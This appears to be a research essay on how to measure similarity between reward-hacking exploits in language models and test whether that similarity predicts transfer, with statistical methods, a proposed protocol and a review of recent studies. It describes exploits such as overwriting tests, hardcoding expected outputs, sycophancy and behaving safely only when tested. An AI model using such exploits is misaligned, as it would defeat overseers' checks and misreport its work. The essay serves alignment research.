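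To check for leaks that nobody thought of, a colleague can shuffle the names of the loopholes in the table of transfer rates before the team sees it. The team then runs its whole procedure on the shuffled table. A metric built from facts about the loopholes should now fail, because those facts are matched with the wrong rates. The constants in the invented case would still predict every left-out pair, which would reveal the leak.

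### Meehl's answer on the law of effect

The law of effect says that rewards, or reinforcers, strengthen the behaviour they follow. Critics of the law charged that psychologists define reinforcers circularly. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied that the definition does no harm if psychologists identify a reinforcer in one situation and then predict its effect in another.

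Meehl imagined a Martian watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. After some practice the rat nearly always turns right, toward a green wall, the North Pole and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. So far, "reinforcer" is just a name for whatever worked in the maze. The Martian then finds that seeds also strengthen pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles, though they might have failed in any of these cases. Meehl called the claim that all reinforcers work across situations the Weak Law of Effect. A stimulus that strengthened one response, but not another that the animal was able to learn, would count against it.

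An experimenter can treat fitted distances in the same way. Suppose they call B near A because transfer from A to B was high in one model fine-tuned on Python tasks. They then predict high transfer in other models, other programming languages, and under reinforcement learning. The original transfer rate can't guarantee any of these results.

Meehl also insisted that psychologists establish, without mentioning reinforcement, whether an animal can learn a response. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by saying the response was impossible to learn. Similarly, experimenters studying exploits should show separately that the model can exploit B, for instance by asking it to. If transfer is then low, they can't blame a lack of skill.

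Meehl allowed exceptions. He thought it next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box, even with food as the reward. Exceptions did not worry him much, since psychologists could list them and look for a pattern. That approach is risky with exploits. Each exception needs its own evidence, because an experimenter who can add exceptions freely after seeing the results is again defining similarity by observed transfer.

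Meehl's argument shows that the Weak Law isn't circular, but not that it is true. In its simple form the law turned out to be false, because being a reinforcer is not a fixed property of a stimulus. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, review experiments by David Premack in which access to a running wheel could reinforce drinking and drinking could reinforce running, depending on which the rat would do more of when free to choose. Premack also found objects that would reinforce some of a monkey's responses but not others.

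How near two loopholes are may also depend on the model. Overwriting a test file and altering a timing record could be close for a model that habitually looks for files to edit, but far apart for one that doesn't. Premack's solution to circularity was to measure how much time an animal spent on each activity before he made one depend on the other. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan consider this a clear improvement on Meehl's approach, though still incomplete. Measuring an untrained model's habits might likewise predict transfer better than a distance taken from another model.

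Meehl's argument is also hard to apply to distances because similarity is a relation between two loopholes, whereas whether seeds strengthen behaviour in many situations is mainly a fact about seeds. If loophole B is easy to exploit, transfer to it from A will be high in every model and programming language. The experimenter will have predicted this correctly without learning anything about whether A and B are alike.

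### Similarity and generalization judgements of images

*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023), a large psychological study, includes a test with independent data, although its best-known curves are not that test. The study used three sets of 120 photographs, showing animals, fruits and vegetables. An earlier project had collected 214,200 ratings, from 0 to 10, of how similar two images were. Marjieh and colleagues then recruited 2,406 people and collected 390,819 separate judgements of generalization. Participants might be told, for example, that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme, and asked how likely it was that the animal in the other picture had it too. The enzyme was fictitious, so technical knowledge did not help.

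Marjieh and colleagues mainly wanted to test Shepard's law. For each set of photographs, they had a table of similarity judgements and a table of generalization judgements. They applied multidimensional scaling to each of the six tables and plotted the table's judgements against the resulting distances. All six gradients fell roughly exponentially. As with Shepard's colour map, the distances were derived from the same judgements they were plotted against, so the method guaranteed that the judgements would generally fall with distance, but not that they would fit well in only four dimensions or follow an exponential curve.

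Across pairs of images, similarity ratings correlated with people's answers about enzymes at .71 for animals, .55 for fruits and .36 for vegetables. These correlations are independent evidence because the ratings existed before Marjieh and colleagues asked anyone about enzymes, and nobody could have adjusted them to fit the answers.

Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to the similarity ratings explains about 50%, 30% and 13% of the variation in generalization. The exponential curves explained 52%, 32% and 20%, but they used distances fitted to the generalization judgements themselves. For animals and fruits, then, the independent ratings did almost as well as the fitted distances.

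A more direct test would plot the generalization judgements against distances derived from the similarity judgements. The data are public, so anyone could make this plot.

These results are encouraging for independent similarity ratings, but they don't test exploit transfer. The participants estimated how likely two things were to share a property, rather than learning a behaviour and using it somewhere new. The closest equivalent for loopholes would be to compare experts' similarity ratings with other experts' guesses about transfer, and the two could agree well even if both were wrong about the model.

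### Correcting for unreliable measurements

The correlation for vegetables may be low because similarity is a poor guide to generalization for vegetables, or because the judgements were noisy. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The standard correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(rₓₓ × rᵧᵧ)

where rₓₓ and rᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself.

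Marjieh and colleagues used this formula to judge their curves, and they also published the figures needed to apply it to the three correlations. They repeatedly split the ratings for each pair of images into random halves and correlated the halves. Because each half contains only half the ratings, the full averages are more reliable than these figures suggest. If the halves correlate at r, the usual estimate for the full set is 2r/(1 + r). This raises the figure for the vegetable generalization judgements, for instance, from .19 to .32.

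| Images | Observed correlation | Half-set reliability, similarity | Half-set reliability, generalization | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | .71 | .89 | .58 | .86 |
| Fruits | .55 | .59 | .42 | .83 |
| Vegetables | .36 | .64 | .19 | .72 |

The corrected values are approximate, but they are much closer together than the originals. Most of the gap between animals and vegetables seems to come from noise. Leaving out the adjustment for half-sets would have given .99, 1.11 and 1.04. The last two are impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

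To estimate the reliability of transfer rates, an experimenter has to train the model several times from different random starting points. Collecting more attempts from one trained model measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show how much the rates vary between training runs. If repeated runs correlate at only .5, even a perfect metric should correlate with a single run at only about √.5, or .71, in absolute value, so an observed correlation of −.6 would be a good result.

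The experimenter should also report the uncorrected value. Low reliability is hard to estimate, and a small error in the estimate can make a weak correlation look strong after correction.

### Shuffling the loopholes

The experimenter also needs to know whether chance could explain the correlation between distance and transfer. An ordinary significance test treats each pair of loopholes as independent evidence. But with seven loopholes, each belongs to six pairs, so a badly written task for G would lower six transfer rates at once.

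The Mantel test avoids this mistake by shuffling the loopholes instead of the pairs. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for exploits:

1. Make one table of the distances between all pairs of loopholes and another of the transfer rates.
2. Multiply each distance by the transfer rate for the same pair, and add up the products. The total is low if large distances go with low transfer.
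3. Shuffle the names of the loopholes in the distance table, so that each loophole takes over the whole row and column of another, and calculate the total again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles, counting the original order as one of them, that give a total at least as low as the real one.

For example, suppose a metric places A, B, F and G at 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a line, so the six distances between them are all different. Suppose also that transfer falls with every increase in distance. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to these positions, and only the original assignment matches the transfer results this well, so p is 1/24, or about 4%. Shuffling the six pairs separately would give 720 arrangements and a p-value of 0.14%, which is 30 times too small.

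Seven loopholes allow 5,040 assignments, few enough for a computer to try them all. If transfer differs by direction, the experimenter can use all 42 rates and shuffle the names in the same way.

However, the test finds too many false associations when neighbouring places have similar values. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of unrelated variables with this pattern at 50 places on a map. When neighbouring values were most similar, a test that should have found a false association 5% of the time found one 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 places, the rate was as high as 55%. Shuffling breaks up this pattern, so the shuffled data are no longer a fair comparison. A variant called the partial Mantel test, which adds the distances on the map as a third table, was supposed to correct this but did not.

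Families of similar loopholes could cause the same problem. Four versions of overwriting a test file would have nearly the same distances and transfer rates, whatever the reason for either, and the test would count them as four separate loopholes. The simplest precaution is to use one loophole from each family.

The Molecular Ecologist's *Should we use Mantel tests in molecular ecology?* (2015) still recommends the Mantel test for data that really consist of dissimilarities between pairs, as exploit transfer data do. But *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association* (2023) notes that critics also say the test often misses real associations. If the test finds no association among only five or six loopholes, that is therefore weak evidence against a metric.

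### Comparison with ease of discovery

A metric could pass any of these tests by tracking only how difficult each exploit is. This is a real concern because EleutherAI found that fine-tuning mostly made models more consistent at exploits they could already find when asked. The natural baseline is therefore how often the model exploits each loophole when asked, before any fine-tuning.

Before reinforcement learning begins, experimenters can measure how often a model produces exploits when asked to. EleutherAI's model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a model trained on documents about exploits, reports that it did so in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the standard version. Both models' exploits were concentrated in the same three classes, in the same order.

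One way to take ease into account is to divide the transfer rate by the amount of room it had to rise:

adjusted transfer = (after − before) / (rate when asked to exploit − before)

Here "before" and "after" are how often the model exploits the loophole without being asked, and the rate when asked comes from the untrained model. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in 2% of attempts before training and 20% afterwards, and the untrained model manages 38% when asked. The adjusted transfer is

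(20 − 2) / (38 − 2) = 18/36 = 0.5

so training closed half the gap between what the model did on its own and what it could already do. For a harder loophole, the figures might be 2% before, 8% after and 14% when asked. The adjusted transfer is again 0.5, although the transfer rate is 6 points instead of 18. A metric that placed the second loophole further away would have been responding to its difficulty.

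The adjustment is unreliable when the model can hardly exploit the loophole even on request. If the model exploits it 2% of the time before training and 4% of the time when asked to, a rise of one percentage point after training gives 0.5, though a rise that small may well be noise. The result can also exceed 1, or be undefined, if training teaches an exploit that the model could not find before. EleutherAI saw two models succeed at one type of exploit, replacing functions with mock versions, only after fine-tuning. A model may also refuse to cheat when asked, which makes an easy loophole look hard.

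The experimenter can therefore compare the two explanations directly by predicting transfer to held-out loopholes, first from the rate when asked and then from the rate and the distance together. If adding the distance doesn't reduce the prediction errors, the metric contributes nothing beyond the rate.

This comparison may be inconclusive with only one trained exploit. In the running example, suppose loopholes B to G are in the same order by ease as by transfer from A. Ease and distance then predict that order equally well. But if the experimenter trains another model on G, ease still predicts the most transfer to B, while a metric that places F next to G predicts the most transfer to F. Because a loophole's ease doesn't depend on which exploit was trained, the order should change with the trained exploit only if transfer depends on something about the pair, such as similarity.

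With all 42 transfer rates from seven trained exploits, the experimenter can make this comparison systematically. They estimate how strongly each exploit spreads in general and how easily each loophole receives transfer, subtract both effects, and test whether distance predicts what is left. The estimates use 13 of the 42 degrees of freedom, leaving 29 for the test.

A comparison can also be too easy. In its later study, EleutherAI achieved a perfect score in predicting which exploits would emerge, but cautioned that the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained to exploit from models that were not. A similarity metric should be tested on whether it can distinguish between loopholes within the same trained model.

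### A protocol

The following procedure combines these precautions. The numbers are suggestions, and an experimenter with more computing power should use more loopholes.

1. Choose at least 16 loopholes from 16 different families, using a written rule to decide what counts as a family. Record any transfer results that the team already knows.
2. Measure how often the untrained model exploits each loophole, both with and without a request to do so. Replace any loophole that it exploits on request in fewer than 10% of attempts.
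3. Set aside eight loopholes at random. If the metric has weights to fit or options to choose, use transfer among the other eight and nothing else.
4. Calculate the distances between the eight held-out loopholes, using only descriptions, ratings and representations that predate any exploit training on them. Run the leakage checks.
5. Publish these distances, the rates from step 2, the analysis code and the results that would count as failure.
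6. Train a separate model on each of the eight held-out exploits, three times each from different random starting points. Train control models on the same tasks without the exploits, in case ordinary training also changes the rates.
7. Measure how often every model exploits the seven loopholes it was not trained on. Subtract the control models' rates, and report the adjusted transfer as well.
8. Run the Mantel test, estimate the reliability of the transfer rates, and compare the metric with ease of discovery.
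9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 with a different family of models, remeasuring ease but leaving the distances alone.

If the three training runs disagree so much that their average reliability is below .5, or if nearly all the transfer rates are close to zero, the experiment is inconclusive. The experimenter should say so instead of counting it for or against the metric.

Otherwise, the metric fails if more than 5% of the shuffles match the transfer rates as well as the real distances do, or if adding distance to ease doesn't improve the predictions. It also fails as a general measure of similarity if it passes with the first family of models but not the second, although it might still be useful for the first. The metric is wrong about a pair of loopholes if it places them close together, the model can exploit both on request, and transfer between them is still lower than for most distant pairs in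 all three runs. The experimenter should report this error and leave the distance between the two loopholes unchanged.

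## What published exploit-transfer experiments show about similarity

In the 2024 study described above, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on four hackable datasets increased reward hacking on four others. The study suggested that researchers could show they understood this kind of generalization by predicting its extent from the datasets alone, before training a model. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with distances between exploits, although a short search could easily have missed one. EleutherAI's forecasts of which exploits will emerge during training come fairly close, but they give a number to each type of exploit, not to each pair. Other researchers have mostly measured transfer in detail and judged similarity in a sentence or two, often after seeing the results.

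### Similarity judged after the results

The 2024 study also judged similarity after seeing the results. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on sycophantic answers to opinion questions, and reward hacking rose on five of the seven other datasets. They then remarked that the two exceptions, which involved selecting code and assisting with email, seemed less similar to the sycophancy questions than the other five did. If they had named the two least similar datasets beforehand, they would have had a 1 in 21 chance of picking this pair by luck. Because they made the remark afterwards, it is only suggestive.

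The view that code selection and the email task are both far from sycophancy also fits the study's main experiment poorly. Training on all four training datasets raised reward hacking by 19 points on code selection, the largest increase on any test dataset, and by one point on the email task, the smallest. The earlier result came from training on sycophancy alone, so the two don't contradict each other. But anyone who holds this view has to explain why the two tasks ended up at opposite extremes once the other three datasets were added.

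*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* comes closer to a usable scale of similarity. It reports three groups of evaluations, seven in total, for models trained on harmless exploits. Two evaluations use held-out examples of the training tasks. Three need strategies similar to the trained ones, such as repeating a key phrase. In the last two, the model has to change the evaluation itself, by picking a more generous grader or rewriting its reward function. The trained models scored above both baselines on five of the seven.

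There are 210 ways to divide seven evaluations into groups of two, three and two. If an experimenter fixed the groups in advance and transfer then decreased from each group to the next without overlap, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the groups are defined only by verbal descriptions, and the results are not all in the same unit, because one evaluation measures the model's score while the others measure how often it performed the intended exploit.

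Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) base a stronger conclusion on a similar judgement in *Countdown-Code*. They built a small environment in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

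Next they gave the models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

In the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by overriding the test so that it always returned True. On HumanEval, the models hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit proxy rewards, not a specific technique.

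In the running example, this is transfer from overwriting a test file (A) to returning stored answers (B). TRACE groups these exploits together, while Thaman's scheme separates them. If they belong together, a fairly narrow heuristic about defeating software tests could cover both; otherwise, a broader disposition is more plausible. The HumanEval rates are the same under either classification. Khalifa and colleagues based their inference on the mechanisms they observed, not on a distance fixed beforehand.

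They counted hacks by having a language model flag any solution that copied specific values from the visible tests or returned fixed values, such as True or False, that would pass them. These criteria describe hardcoding, so the fact that the hacks they found on HumanEval were hardcoding is not very surprising. The criteria also allow a narrower explanation. A model that had learned to make a checking function return True may have done the same in its answers to HumanEval problems, and the language model could have flagged those answers as hacks. It would help to know how many of the flagged solutions only returned True.

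A further experiment ties the transfer to the trained exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized hacking in the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Ordinary practice at arithmetic therefore can't explain most of the rise.

The same environment could also provide a better test of similarity. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model given only reinforcement learning, always hacked by changing the target number to one it could reach. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to change the target and another to override the test, then measure both on the same new loopholes. A similarity metric would have to predict which copy exploited each loophole more, which is harder than explaining a single rise.

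*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes four games with built-in loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim that wrong answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score. The paper reports that such exploits can transfer in "structured but limited ways". However, even a full table of transfer between the four games would be too small to test a two-dimensional map, for the reasons given earlier.

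### Two models and the same loopholes

EleutherAI's experiments with its djinn test bed show that similarity between loopholes can't fully explain transfer. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on the same 371 examples, covering 13 types of exploit, and tested them all on another 13 types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the loophole in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

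Suppose a metric gives each held-out type a distance from the trained types, and that the rate of exploiting depends on nothing else. The two models should then have the same rates, because their training examples and test loopholes were the same. To explain the difference, the curve itself has to vary between models. In the formula used earlier,

response = v · e^(−λd)

a fivefold difference at one distance could arise because Qwen's v is a fifth as large, or because its λd is greater by ln 5, or about 1.6. The averages can't distinguish these cases, but the rates for separate exploit types could. If only v differs, Qwen's rate should be about a fifth of GPT-OSS's at every distance. If only λ differs, the ratio should become more extreme as distance grows. In both cases the explanation lies in the models, because v and λ belong to them and d belongs to the loopholes.

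One could avoid this by using each model's own internal representations, which might put the loopholes further apart for Qwen than for GPT-OSS. But a fixed distance between loopholes cannot explain why Qwen's rate rose from under 5% to about 35% when EleutherAI added a request to the prompt and left the loopholes unchanged. It seems more likely that the two models were about equally good at finding exploits but differed in how readily they used them unasked. EleutherAI suspects that this propensity changes more slowly in Qwen, which would also fit the trouble EleutherAI had getting Qwen models to learn hacking by reinforcement learning.

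These percentages are rates after training, not transfer rates. EleutherAI reports that fine-tuning significantly increased GPT-OSS's hacking on held-out exploits with or without the request, and Qwen's only with it. It did not measure how similar the held-out types were to the trained ones, so transfer cannot be plotted against similarity. The range of similarity may also be quite small, because all the types occur in coding problems and every problem description contains hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

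A weak model can appear to transfer an exploit by accident. One exploit type in djinn takes advantage of tests that cover too few cases. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, often passed these tests with honest attempts that failed on unusual inputs the tests didn't include. An experimenter who fitted distances to its results might place this exploit close to the trained ones, even though the model was just writing bad code.

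The value of v can also depend on the training material. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained models to find loopholes in regulations and measured the share of known loopholes they found. Some regulations were historical, and others were synthetic or fictional with planted loopholes. Models trained directly on the synthetic and fictional sets found about 52% of the loopholes in each. The best version of the model trained only on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more in both sets, though it was trained on neither.

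If transfer depended only on distance, nothing should beat training on the target itself, where the distance is zero. Training on historical regulations probably did better because they contain several interacting loopholes, so the model has more to learn after it finds the first. How much the model learns in training can therefore matter more than how close the training environment is to the target. The 15-point figure may be somewhat too high because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, compared after the results were in.

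### An expected exploit that did not appear

A prediction based on similarity failed in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of hackable coding environments. The models found a wide range of exploits, including overwriting tests, returning expected outputs, ending a program early with a success code, and defining an object that equals everything. These four are loopholes A to D of the running example. Because training rewarded all of them together, the experiment can't show how much learning any one of them would have led the models to use the others.

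Both models also hacked more in environments they had not trained on. In one, a model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was allowed. The trained model hacked more there, but mainly by doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results while the timer ran. It had already learned to compute answers before a timer starts. An experimenter might call this distant transfer when comparing environments, but would call it reuse of an exploit the model had already learned when comparing exploits.

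The gains were uneven. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected the trained models to exploit some environments every time, including one called log_hacks that resembled part of the training, but the models did not do so reliably. This similarity judgement preceded the results and turned out to be wrong, but it was published only alongside them, so readers can't tell how firm it was.

Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a toolkit of specific strategies. They argue that a general drive for reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a reward to game, whereas their models did best in situations close to training. But log_hacks was also close to training, so a toolkit that works wherever a task resembles training doesn't explain the failure either. They also say that the model may lack the capability or creativity for an exploit or may not explore enough to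 find one, and that it does better when it is obvious how the environment calculates the reward.

All of these are plausible. Together, however, they can cover every possible result:

| Environment | If the model exploits it | If the model does not exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles training | The toolkit applies | The model lacked the ability, or explored too little |
| Does not resemble training | The reward was obvious | The toolkit does not apply |

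If experimenters can choose freely among these explanations after seeing a result, they can explain any result. To prevent this, they need to measure each influence separately from the transfer it is supposed to explain.

There is already some evidence about exploration. In a maze environment, the model could have searched the file system, found the file containing the reward function, and noticed that it was easy to game. It rarely looked, but on the few occasions when it did, it gamed the reward successfully. That suggests treating the rate of exploiting as a product:

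rate = (chance of finding the loophole) × (chance of exploiting it once found)

In a hypothetical example, a model finds the loophole in one environment in 5% of attempts and exploits it in 90% of those, so its exploit rate is 4.5%. In another environment, it finds the loophole in 80% of attempts and exploits it in 50% of those, so the rate is 40%. The second rate is nearly nine times as high, even though the model is less likely to exploit that loophole once it has found it. If similarity to training mostly affects where a model searches, a steep change in exploit rate with similarity would be weak evidence about the model's tendency to exploit the loopholes it finds.

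The model may have failed to exploit the maze because it explored too little. The experimenter can check this by showing the model the reward function at the start. If the model still doesn't exploit the maze, too little exploration was not the reason. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that a slight penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged exploration, which they could test by retraining without the penalty.

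Meehl's argument requires checking whether the model can exploit log_hacks, which the experimenter can do by asking it to. If it succeeds, the failed prediction counts against the similarity judgement. People who haven't seen the results could rate how obvious the reward is in each environment. It would be better to state the scoring rule in only half of the prompts, since this changes how obvious the reward is without changing the loophole.

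Yudelson and Ivanov say that some of the generalization still confuses them and that their training may have been too weak or not varied enough. The toolkit explanation may well be right, but researchers need to state, before the next experiment, which tools the model has and where they should work.

### Transfer and the geometry of a reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports transfer in both directions between three exploits, which few studies do. The researchers trained a model on sycophancy, length bias (padding answers to make them longer) or code gaming, and then measured all three. Before this training, the rates were 36.2% for sycophancy, 8.1% for length bias and 4.2% for code gaming. The table shows the rise in percentage points, with the new rate as a multiple of the old one in brackets.

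| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length bias | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2 (×2.0) | 27.1 (×4.3) | 24.1 (×6.7) |
| Length bias | 5.6 (×1.2) | 44.2 (×6.5) | 18.4 (×5.4) |
| Code gaming | 22.5 (×1.6) | 23.3 (×3.9) | 57.1 (×14.6) |

Sycophancy and code gaming raised each other by almost the same number of points but by very different multiples. The transfer therefore appears symmetric when measured in points, but appears to run mostly from sycophancy to code gaming when measured in multiples.

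The paper also relates transfer to similarity, using a plot in which sycophantic and padded answers occupy nearly the same region and code gaming forms a separate cluster nearby. It says that the transfer of an exploit detector closely mirrors this geometry. A detector trained on sycophancy scored 0.77 on length bias, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 on code gaming. A detector trained on length bias scored 0.75 on sycophancy and 0.55 on code gaming.

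The plot shows the internal representations of the reward model, which scores answers during training, and the detector takes those same representations as input. If two kinds of exploit overlap in these representations, a detector that detects one will tend to detect the other. The agreement between the plot and the detector's scores is therefore close to what the design would lead us to expect, although it isn't circular in the way a fitted distance is, because the plot wasn't derived from those scores.

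The exploits spread within a different model, the one that writes the answers, so two exploits that are close in the reward model need not be close in that one. The transfer rates suggest that they may not be. Sycophancy and length bias overlap on the plot, yet training on length bias raised sycophancy by only 5.6 points, the smallest of the six effects between different exploits. Training on sycophancy raised length bias by 27.1 points, the largest. Transfer between these two exploits averages about 16 points over both directions, the least of any pair even though they are the nearest on the plot. The average is 23 for sycophancy and code gaming and 21 for length bias and code gaming.

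Shepard's formula for combining the two directions gives a less clear answer. With the rates after training, the similarity is 0.62 for sycophancy and length bias, 0.61 for sycophancy and code gaming, and 0.47 for length bias and code gaming. Sycophancy and length bias, which overlap on the plot, are then narrowly the most similar pair. With the rises in those rates, the values are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.41, and the same pair is the least similar. Much of the difference comes from the sycophancy that the model already showed before this training, which only the first calculation includes.

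The plot is also a poor source of distances. It uses t-SNE, which flattens a space of many dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together, and the gaps between its clusters can be misleading. Because the plot shows finished exploits, someone has to produce examples of each exploit before measuring anything. An experimenter could do better by measuring distances in the full space of the untrained model that writes the answers.

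The effects of training on all three exploits at once would be hard to predict even from good distances between exploits. This training raised length bias to 78.1%, compared with 52.3% after training on length bias alone, but sycophancy and code gaming were slightly lower than after training on each alone.

### Distances measured before training

Research on emergent misalignment comes closest to an advance test. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's representations before fine-tuning could predict which questions would draw such answers.

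One experiment used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning the model, the researchers measured the cosine distance between a layer's activity on each prompt and its average activity on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so prompts near the fine-tuning data had not already been getting more evil answers.

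Li and colleagues calculate the distances without using the fine-tuned model's answers, but in each case they report the layer whose distances correlate best with those answers. This is the best-of-many problem described earlier. They also show that the relationship holds across many layers, so the search probably exaggerated the correlation of −0.73 without creating the trend. The correlation also applies to averages of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so distance would probably predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

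It is less clear what the distance measures. For three of the four training datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, perhaps because those datasets consist of requests for advice. Open-ended questions may also leave more room for harmful answers, which could partly explain why distance predicts evilness. It can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues found no link between open-endedness and distance for insecure code, where distance still predicted evilness.

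The format of the training data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If format also affects transfer between exploits, a metric that compares only what each exploit does to the grader would miss an important factor. Researchers could measure this effect by training a model to exploit a loophole in one format and testing it on the same loophole in another.

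The simple distance also failed to predict how misalignment changed when Li and colleagues reworded the prompts or added random text to them. A more flexible measure, fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on the original prompts, predicted these changes reasonably well. The fitted measure therefore outperformed the independent one on results that were not used to fit it, though rewording a prompt is a much smaller change than moving to a new loophole.

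*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that a model's activity on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Neither study measured exploits, and giving a harmful answer is rather different from finding and using a flaw in a grader.

An experimenter could try the same method on djinn by comparing the untrained model's activity on prompts with different loopholes. Since those prompts are mostly about the coding problem, the distances might reflect the problems more than the loopholes. Pairing the same problems with every loophole would remove much of the difference due to the problems. The experimenter could then use transfer among 13 of the exploit types to choose the layer, and test whether distances at that layer predict transfer among the other 13.
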